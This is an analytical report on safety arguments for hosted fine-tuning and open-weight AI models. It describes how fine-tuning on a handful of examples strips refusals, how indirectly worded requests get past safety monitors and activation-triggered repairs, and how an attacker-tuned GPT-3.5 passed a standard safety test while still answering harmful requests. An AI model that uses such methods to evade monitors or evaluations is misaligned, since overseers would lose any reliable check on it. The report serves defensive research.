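How many harmful training examples are caught depends on the checker. Qi and colleagues ran several checkers on the hundred harmful examples they had used to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Of two other widely used tools, Perspective flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% of the requests and 27% of the answers. GPT-4, which judged each example against the usage policy, gave all hundred the worst score. The checks OpenAI was running on its fine-tuning service at the time stopped none of them.

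A host in 2026 can use a much better checker than any of these, but researchers have still defeated the screening of commercial fine-tuning services. No checker can prevent harmless data from eroding a model's safeguards, because the data contains nothing harmful to detect.

A minimum dataset size doesn't help much either. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* requires at least ten examples, but ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The guide says that so few examples won't noticeably influence the model's responses. That is probably good advice for someone improving a customer-service bot, but it doesn't hold for removing refusals.

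So screening can support the claim that customers who upload openly harmful data will fail and that the host will know who they are, but not the claim that tuned copies still refuse harmful requests. It also requires the host to inspect data that customers may consider confidential.

### Adding safety examples and repairing the model afterwards

Since the host carries out the training, it can add refusal examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With ten, it was 72.1%. Refusal examples helped less with harmless data. Adding 500 of them to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 was no better. In every case the model was less safe than before training.

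Repairing the model after the customer's training has worked better. *Safety at One Shot* does this with a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. After training on it, the Llama model in the table above went from answering 95.5% of harmful requests to none. Mistral fell to 16.4% and Qwen to 10.0%, slightly below their rates before the customer's training. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts, and also returned to zero. Its score on the customer's task slipped from 100 to 99.8. The repair takes a minute or two of computing time.

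The method in *SLDR*, from October 2026, is more elaborate:

1. The host finds the layer that most increases refusal when strengthened and the layer that most decreases it.
2. After the customer's training, it trains a small add-on for those two layers, using 100 examples of harmful requests with safe answers.
3. When a request arrives, the host compares the model's internal representation of it with those of known harmful and known harmless requests.
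4. It switches on the add-on only if the request looks more like the harmful ones. Everything else goes to the customer's model as the customer trained it.

The researchers compared this defence with earlier ones on a version of Llama 3.1 trained on film reviews, with harmful examples making up between 0% and 20% of the data. The table shows averages across those mixtures.

| Defence | Unsafe answers | Accuracy on the customer's task |
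|---|---|---|
| None | 11.54% | 92.39% |
| One-example repair | 4.14% | 90.55% |
| Lisa, which alternates safety training with the customer's | 1.70% | 74.17% |
| Antidote, which removes harmful parameters afterwards | 1.50% | 84.86% |
| SLDR | 0.08% | 92.32% |

A customer who pays for a model that sorts film reviews will not accept an 18-point loss of accuracy, so a host is unlikely to use Lisa, regardless of its effect on safety.

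The one-example repair worked fully on Llama when its inventors tested it, but only partly in this study, where it also left 15.1% of a Mistral model's answers unsafe. The tests differ in their data and scoring, but the gap is a reason to trust SLDR's figures less too, since they also come from its inventors. The 11.54% starting point is also rather low, though SLDR did well in harder tests. It cut the Mistral model's unsafe answers from 49.4% to 0.1%, and its score stayed near zero when harmful examples made up as much as 90% of the data. Li and colleagues warn more generally that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another, and that how well they work depends on the model.

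A host that applies such a repair to every copy has decent evidence that refusals return to about their old level in models fine-tuned by customers who mean no harm. The evidence is much weaker for customers who know about the repair and plan around it.

### Testing each copy before it goes into service

A host can also test a model after fine-tuning. Before a customer can deploy a tuned model, Microsoft simulates conversations with it and checks the answers for harmful content. If a customer pauses a training job, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it releases the partly trained version.

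Hosted fine-tuning puts in doubt the claim that the safeguards in real use match the ones the red team attacked. This kind of test can restore that claim if the host puts no copy into service unless it refuses about as often as the original. A few hundred requests are enough to detect the accidental damage that researchers have reported. With 330 requests, sampling error on a rate of around 30% is about five percentage points either way, so the 31.8% measured after fine-tuning on Alpaca is clearly different from the original 5.5%. Small changes are harder to detect, since a copy that fails none of 330 requests could still have a true failure rate of nearly 1%.

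Fine-tuning weakens refusals more in some categories than in others, so the host should check results by category as well as overall, though thirty requests about malware is a small sample. The host should also repeat the test after every round of training, since Microsoft, for one, lets customers continue training a model they have already tuned.

A deliberate attacker can fine-tune a model to pass a safety test and still give harmful answers elsewhere. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests in a standard test, but to 63.3% under conditions the test did not cover. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a model is safe if the customer is honest, but weak evidence otherwise.

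### What classifiers catch when refusals are gone

If a fine-tuned model may not refuse harmful requests, the developer has to rely more on classifiers. Customers can't change the classifiers by fine-tuning the model, but they may be able to change them in other ways. Microsoft, for example, blocks requests and answers above a set severity by default, but lets customers configure all of these policies. A developer who relies on such filters in a safety case has to set a minimum level of filtering that no customer can go below.

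It also has to know how well the filters work when the model doesn't refuse, and the usual tests don't measure that. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows why. Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests in three ways (indirect, direct and blunt) without changing the intent. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B complied at least once in eight tries with 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

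Karne then tried seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text classifiers, and three read the model's internal activations. Each used a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. In all three wordings, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. With indirect wording, the text classifiers' share was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large for refused requests as for answered ones. Apparently, both the model and the monitors mistakenly treat blunt language as the sign of harm.

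A developer who treats refusals and monitors as independent layers will therefore overestimate their combined protection. Gemma answered 11% of the direct requests, and the classifier Qwen3Guard missed 11% of them. If the two failed independently, about 1.2% of requests would get past both, but 3.4% did.

The text classifiers take only the request as input, so fine-tuning the model doesn't change their results. This means we can use Karne's numbers to work out what happens when a customer trains the refusals away. The table shows the share of the 647 requests that would get an answer, first from the model with its refusals intact and then from a copy that never refuses.

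| Classifier | Indirect wording | Direct wording | Blunt wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50% → 85% | 7% → 23% | 1% → 6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 39% → 60% | 3% → 11% | under 1% → 1% |
| WildGuard | 28% → 46% | 3% → 12% | under 1% → 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% → 41% | 7% → 26% | 1% → 24% |

For blunt requests, two of the classifiers stop nearly everything that the refusals used to stop, so losing the refusals makes almost no difference. With direct wording, three or four times as many requests get through. With indirect wording, 1.5 to 1.7 times as many get through, and the increase is smaller only because so many got through already. An attacker would choose indirect wording, and even the best of these classifiers misses four in ten of those requests.

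Adding more monitors of the same kind does little. With the total false-alarm rate held at 1%, no pair of monitors did better than the best single monitor when either could raise the flag, and all seven together did worse. Retraining worked better. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, its catch rate on indirect requests that Gemma answers rose from 24% to 89%. False alarms on innocent questions that contain a violent word, such as how to kill a Python process, also rose, from 0.4% to 9%, but a further variant halved the higher rate. A host can make such an improvement once and apply it to every customer's copy the same day.

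The tested monitors are general-purpose public tools, and the requests are single English messages from public benchmarks. A company's own classifier for biological weapons may do much better, so a developer should not use these percentages in its safety case. The tests also cover only monitors that check requests. A classifier that reads the model's answer might do better on indirect questions, because the answer has to contain the harmful material however the question is worded.

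Karne tested the monitors that read activations on an untouched model, so a host would have to test them again on tuned copies.

The findings also matter for SLDR, which switches on its repair only when the internal representation of a request looks harmful. One of Karne's monitors, Latent Guard, decides in much the same way, and it caught only 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Karne did not test SLDR, but the same requests might well fail to trigger its repair and reach the unrepaired model.

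### Who may fine-tune, and which models

Vetting customers supports the claim that few of those who get fine-tuning access want to cause serious harm. In the uplift model, vetting lowers the number of attempts per year, whether or not the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests. There is little public evidence on how well vetting works. In late 2026, the most effective restriction companies use is limiting which models customers can fine-tune.

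OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never used the service have been unable to create training jobs, and since July 2, so have those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create them until January 6, 2027. The service was already some way behind OpenAI's best models. In May, a customer in the company's forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed only GPT-4.1 variants and the reasoning model o4-mini as open to tuning.

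Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, offers slightly more. As of May, it listed versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, o4-mini and several open-weight models. By June it also offered GPT-5, but only for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way to grade answers instead of the answers themselves. Customers can tune o4-mini this way without special permission, but they need an invitation from Microsoft to tune GPT-5.

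Google offers the most recent model for fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* explains that Google's simpler developer service has had no models available to tune since May 2025, but its cloud platform does have them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026. Google released several Gemini 4 models on the same platform that month but announced no tuning for them.

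Anthropic has been the most restrictive about fine-tuning. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (November 2024) announced tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest model, and described Bedrock, Amazon's AI platform, as the only managed service for tuning any Claude model. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model on AWS's published list of models that customers can tune, which also included Amazon's own Nova family.

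So no customer can simply sign up and fine-tune GPT-6, Gemini 4 or a current Claude model. The companies may have commercial reasons for this as much as safety ones, and private arrangements may exist. As a result, most hosted fine-tuning now involves models for which a developer might still be able to make an inability argument. Where the developer can make that argument, the loss of refusals matters much less.

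Other controls apply after a customer gets access. A business that tunes a model often serves it to thousands of its own users, and a host that sees only the business can't tell which user is misusing the model. Since November 11, Google Cloud has let such businesses attach an anonymous label for each user to their requests, so Google can act against one user instead of suspending all of them. This depends on the business labeling its users honestly. Google also has a version of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity work that only projects on an approved list can use. A developer could use a similar list for fine-tuning.

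### Withdrawing a tuned model

The developer can switch off any copy of the model only if customers never get the weights. Microsoft, for example, doesn't let customers download a model that they tune for use through its hosted API.

Hosts regularly use this power for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, along with every tuned version of them, on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last date for new training jobs. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Amazon removes a model from all its regions after the model's end date, and requests to it then fail. Microsoft deletes a tuned model's deployment after 15 days without use, though the customer can deploy the model again.

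These examples show that hosts can withdraw models, but not that they would do so quickly in an emergency. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's government-ordered suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is better evidence that a host can act quickly.

A developer whose model runs on several clouds also has to make sure that every host will shut it down when asked. In February 2026, as OpenAI's own service was nearing its end, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, announced that existing customers could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o for longer. Amazon likewise allows private agreements that keep a model available after its end date. Neither practice is wrong, but the safety case should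 state who can order a shutdown at each host and how long it takes, since withdrawal can't take back answers that an attacker already has.

### Does restricting weights miss the target?

If customers can strip a hosted model's refusals for twenty cents, a developer may gain little by keeping the weights to itself. Gomes (2026) makes this argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. People mainly justify restricting open weights on the grounds that attackers can fine-tune the safeguards away. But Qi and colleagues did that to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service as well as to Llama 2, and Gomes says that most commercial offerings include fine-tuning. A policy that restricts only the release of weights would then close one route without making safeguards any harder to remove by fine-tuning.

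This is right about safeguards inside the weights. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the hosted model did worse than the open one. Anyone who defends closed models by saying their refusals are safe from tampering is relying on a protection that fine-tuning access removes.

The argument fails as a comparison of risks, because removing the refusals is only one step towards causing harm. Someone who downloads a model faces no classifier, but someone who removes the refusals from a hosted model still has to send every request through the host's classifiers, from an account the host can ban, to a copy the host can delete. On Karne's figures, the four text classifiers would still stop between 15% and 59% of indirect requests to a hosted copy with no refusals, and between 74% and 89% of direct ones.

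The premise about commercial offerings is also out of date. As of late 2026, the best closed models are not open to general fine-tuning, so the shared weakness is mostly hypothetical for them.

The strength of this reply depends on how the host runs its service. If a company lets customers turn the filters off, keeps no logs and never tests tuned copies, the main difference between its service and an open release is that it could withdraw the model, and it would have little idea when to do so. OpenAI's service in 2023, which accepted all of Qi and colleagues' harmful data, was closer to that than it should have been. A developer has to show that its controls are on and that they work on tuned copies, not just that it hosts the model.

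Gomes also makes a broader argument, which the reply doesn't address. Most countries lack the hardware to train advanced models, so downloadable weights are one of their few ways to build their own AI capacity. Restricting the weights without offering an alternative may push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools. These risks are serious, but Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more of this activity where auditors can see it, and so concedes that a host's outside controls have some value.

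## Can a model be shown safe with its safeguards removed?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. It can still argue that the release is safe by claiming that the model could not enable serious harm even without safeguards, that it adds little to what attackers already have, or that it helps defenders enough to make up for the misuse. The best-documented attempt at such an argument is the one OpenAI made when it released its gpt-oss model in August 2025.

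### What an inability argument has to cover

Inability arguments suit open weights because they never depended on the developer running the model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* works out the argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure. It concentrates on the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
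2. It turns each combination into tasks it can test. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
3. It tests the model on its own, under human supervision, or in experiments with human participants.
4. It argues that the model does not lift any attacker to the next level of skill, for example by letting the non-expert perform like a cybersecurity apprentice.

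This works for familiar kinds of attack. Developers can't test for attacks nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring for those. The developer watches how people use the model, and when a new kind of attack appears, responds and revises the safety case. After an open release, the developer can follow public reports of attacks but can't see what people do with private copies. The template's term for this problem is a "defeater", a reason a claim may be false despite the evidence for it. According to the template, a safety case for an open model may need more foresight because the developer can't take the model offline.

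Better tools cause a similar problem. Attackers can combine a model with scaffolding, meaning software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer either argue that future scaffolding will make little difference or monitor it and reassess the model. Reassessing an open model may produce a useful warning, but the developer can't then withdraw the model.

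Their safety cases also cover a fixed period, after which the developer has to renew them. Copies of an open model can be used indefinitely, so its developer has to predict how much attackers' methods will improve over several years. The developer of a hosted model can leave that question to the next review.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could through fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this worst-case test. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little help in judging a version that an attacker has modified.

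The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, at least a million dollars for computing and the ability to collect specialist data, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, using web search practice, public and in-house biology questions, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. They trained another version for cyberattacks, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

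The researchers tested whether either version reached "High", the level below Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared the versions with human experts, a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

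The table gives the biology results from Wallace and colleagues. The expert scores also draw on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge: practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
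| ProtocolQA: fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Clearly better |

Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the released version, o3 comes first on tacit knowledge too, so the one-point lead means little. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

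Cyber training made little difference. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, and training on more cyber challenges did not fix them. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to avoid detection on a live system.

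OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### How strong is the gpt-oss evidence?

The study is good evidence that an attacker with a few million dollars could not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3 using the methods of mid-2025. OpenAI used better training tools than most attackers have, and it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations made by outside reviewers.

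One of the reviewers, the independent AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), had asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the model scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the thresholds. The thresholds matter a great deal in an inability argument, because there are no safeguards to rely on if the developer has set them wrongly.

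The biology result also depended heavily on a few tests. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this study, provides some independent support, since every model scored below the experts on it too.

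The study did not cover attackers with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result for others to build on. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also describe their training sets as small and their scaffolding as simple.

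Researchers differ on the best training method for such a test. Clymer and colleagues (2024) preferred supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples. If a model still fails at a task after studying good solutions, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because this method can only reward successes the model reaches. OpenAI considered reinforcement learning the most suitable technique for a reasoning model and tried supervised training only briefly, for cyber, where it didn't help. A developer repeating the test should probably use both methods in each field.

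Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that before testing begins, developers should describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI specified most of these but not how long the attacker would keep trying, which matters because open weights remain available indefinitely.

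### Have other developers run the same test?

Very few developers of frontier open-weight models have reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one model with such a report, gpt-oss. There is no clear sign that this has changed since. Some companies may test privately, but private tests can't support a public safety case.

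Earlier disclosures gave little detail. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a brief evaluation of how its Qwen-2.5 models respond to requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1.

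Expectations that developers will run worst-case fine-tuning tests have risen faster than reporting of the results. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call these tests a necessary step before an open release. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI arranged for vetted security partners to evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published the weights. This is useful, but it is not the same as training the model to be as dangerous as possible and reporting the scores.

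### How much danger do the safeguards hide?

On the long-form biology questions in OpenAI's study, for example, the original gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After it was trained not to refuse, and given some further training, it scored higher than the experts. A developer who tested only the original would have recorded a score of about zero for a model with considerable knowledge of biology.

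Dombrowski and colleagues, from the research group FAR.AI, measured this difference across two families of open models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. They call it the safety gap. To estimate how dangerous a model is, they multiply two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in the product of accuracy and compliance before and after someone removes the safeguards.

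The researchers removed safeguards either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by refusal ablation, which edits the weights to cancel the internal signal behind refusals. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the safeguards had hidden the models' knowledge, not removed it.

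The gap grew with model size. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. At 95% compliance, effective dangerous capability would be 0.52 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one. With safeguards on, nearly all the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so someone who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger.

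The formula understates the growth in one respect, because it doesn't account for guessing. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. After a standard correction for this, the small model scores about 40% and the large one about 80%, so measured knowledge roughly doubles.

The measure may exaggerate in other respects. Picking the right option on a harmless question is easier than guiding someone through a real attack, and Dombrowski and colleagues say models may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless stand-ins. Fine-tuning also lowered the stripped models' accuracy on ordinary trivia by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the loss was smaller in larger models and refusal ablation largely avoided it. The pattern is what one would expect if larger models know more and refusals are equally easy to remove at every size, but results from two model families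 with fairly basic safeguards can't establish a general law.

### When inability arguments run out

An inability argument fails once a model that has been retrained and had its safeguards removed can do the tasks used as proxies for a real attack. For some closed models, developers can already no longer rule this out with confidence. OpenAI could not rule it out for Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026. Zhang reports that six months earlier, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and that Anthropic expected clear answers to become harder to get.

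Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so if a lag of 6 to 12 months holds, an open model of similar ability will appear between March and September 2027. Its developer could not honestly argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm through cyberattacks, although it might still be able to argue this for biology.

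Tse and colleagues recommend a safety margin under which an open model counts as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody oversees its use. This is sensible given how much a red team might miss, but it means that inability arguments stop working for open-weight developers at a lower level of capability.

### Marginal risk

A developer that can't show a model to be harmless may still be able to show that publishing it changes little. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

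M = R_new − R_existing

R_new is the yearly risk once the model is released, and R_existing is the yearly risk without it. The uplift calculation for the hosted assistant compared the world with the assistant to a world with no assistant. Here the baseline is the world as it is, including every open model people have already downloaded.

The marginal-risk argument holds when attackers can already download an equally capable model, because withholding another one then protects nobody and denies the public its benefits. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene after release.

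Nobody can measure yearly risk directly, so developers compare test scores instead. This requires good evidence about other companies' models, which a safeguard-based argument does not. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and gave the rival open models no comparable training or tools. Wallace and colleagues point out that this understates the worst the rivals could do. It makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so the bias is on the cautious side.

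Models with equal scores can still pose different risks. A model that fits on one graphics processor may be easier for attackers to run and retrain than a larger one with the same scores. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors their comparison leaves out.

The choice of baseline can also determine the result. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. When Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the process, OpenAI added them and found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. The case for a small marginal risk became stronger because two other companies had just published their models.

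Closed models make a poor baseline for an open release, because their developers can still fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model. If a company publishes weights because a rival's hosted model can already do the same things, a temporary risk becomes permanent, since the company can't recall the weights.

### How small increases add up

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If n developers publish models in turn, their marginal risks add up to the whole change since the start:

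M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ = Rₙ − R₀

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 0.1 successful attacks a year, and that each new model adds 0.09. Every release passes, but after ten of them there are 0.9 more successful attacks a year than before the first, nine times the limit for a single release. If releases were measured against the original baseline instead, the second would fail, because the total increase would be 0.18.

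Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually push capability to High or Critical without a clear jump from any single release. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes the lack of systematic tracking and warns that people may discover that open models have crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused them.

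A fixed baseline, such as the models available on a particular date, would prevent this drift. But the developer of the tenth model could correctly reply that the other nine have already been released and that holding back its own would achieve almost nothing. Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to what one company's decision will change, but a government can't use it to judge whether the total risk has become too high. No single developer can limit the total, so somebody would have to set a common limit.

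Marginal risk arguments also fail for an open model that is clearly the most capable. No comparable open model exists to serve as a baseline, so its developer has to show that the extra capability is harmless, which is again an inability argument. Marginal risk arguments are most useful to developers who release a model after others have openly released comparable ones.

### What are open weights good for?

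Open weights have large benefits that any decision to restrict them has to take into account. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which an ordinary API doesn't allow, and check its developer's claims. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

Users also benefit. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. People can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, or use them where internet access is unreliable. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic health conversations, and the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger model more than 3 million times a month.

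Like Gomes, Tse and colleagues also argue that open weights spread power beyond a few rich companies and countries. Z.AI's commercial interest in this argument doesn't make it wrong.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* leaves benefits out of the risk analysis and assumes that somebody has already weighed them when deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under this approach, a society could reasonably accept more risk from a useful open model than from a useless one, but a developer couldn't cite cheaper medical software as evidence that an attack is less likely. Better defences could still count in the risk analysis because they can reduce the harm.

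### Do open models help defenders enough?

Some people argue that open releases make society harder to attack. Security teams can adapt an open model to their own systems, search their software for flaws and respond to incidents without depending on a few closed providers. Tse and colleagues account for society's defences in their risk thresholds. A release crosses the threshold when the model's capability, its likely attackers and the conditions of its use together exceed what society can withstand. Whether a given model is acceptable to release could therefore depend on how well defended the society is.

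In the earlier invented example, there was 1 successful attack a year with a stripped copy in circulation, and the developer could accept 0.11. Defences would therefore have to stop 89% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Only defences that exist because of the open release should count, and it is hard to show which ones do. Tse and colleagues mention checks on DNA orders, stronger cybersecurity and public education about misinformation as ways to build resilience. Governments and companies can do most of this without anyone publishing a frontier model's weights.

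OpenAI and Google already give approved users special access to hosted models for defensive security work, so a developer who publishes weights to help defenders has to explain why such access would not be enough. Some defenders have good reasons to want open weights. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left every user without access for more than two weeks. A security team running an open model on its own servers does not face that risk. Smaller organisations and those in poorer countries may never get onto a company's approved list.

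Evidence on whether openness helps attackers or defenders more is limited. Zhang doubts that it favours defence, at least in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs only one flaw while defenders have to protect everything. Those who run critical systems also can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them freely. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests a short-term advantage for attackers.

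The resilience argument is probably more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Once a defender finds a software flaw, the vendor can fix it for every customer, although many will install the fix late. Vaccines and treatments for a new pathogen take far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

Even in cybersecurity, open release lowers the overall risk only if defences spread faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them, according to Tse and colleagues. To show this, a developer would need evidence of how quickly hospitals, utilities and software companies adopt new defences, which no test of the model can provide. Defenders also have less time to install fixes as models get better at turning newly found flaws into working attacks. A developer can gain some time by giving defenders the model first, but once the weights are public, it cannot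 slow attackers down if defenders fall behind.

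## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that they survive fine-tuning?

The developer of an open model could rely less on society's defences if the model's own safeguards were hard to remove. Of the three ways researchers have tried to do this, the most promising is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained this way takes far more retraining to become dangerous than one protected by earlier methods, but for the models tested so far, that retraining still costs less than $100 of computing time.

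### How the three approaches work

To filter training data, the developer decides which topics the model should know nothing about, removes documents on them and trains the model from scratch on the rest. If the filter lets too much through, the developer may find out only at the end of an expensive training run.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects examples of the knowledge it wants to remove (the forget set) and of the knowledge it wants to keep (the retain set). It then trains the model further so that its internal activations change on the forget set but stay the same on the retain set. One such method, circuit breaking, changes the activations that dangerous text produces until they no longer resemble the originals.

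Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards withstand attacks that modify its weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced a well-known version, TAR. The developer first applies unlearning, then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights until the simulated attacks fail. Real attackers may use attacks the developer did not simulate, and Casper and colleagues note that this kind of training has so far covered only a narrow range of attacks.

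### Filtering in a language model

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on threat-related biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in. The rest, about 8% of the total, go to a small classifier that checks whether they are about the unwanted topics. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklist terms.

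The researchers measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the public test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

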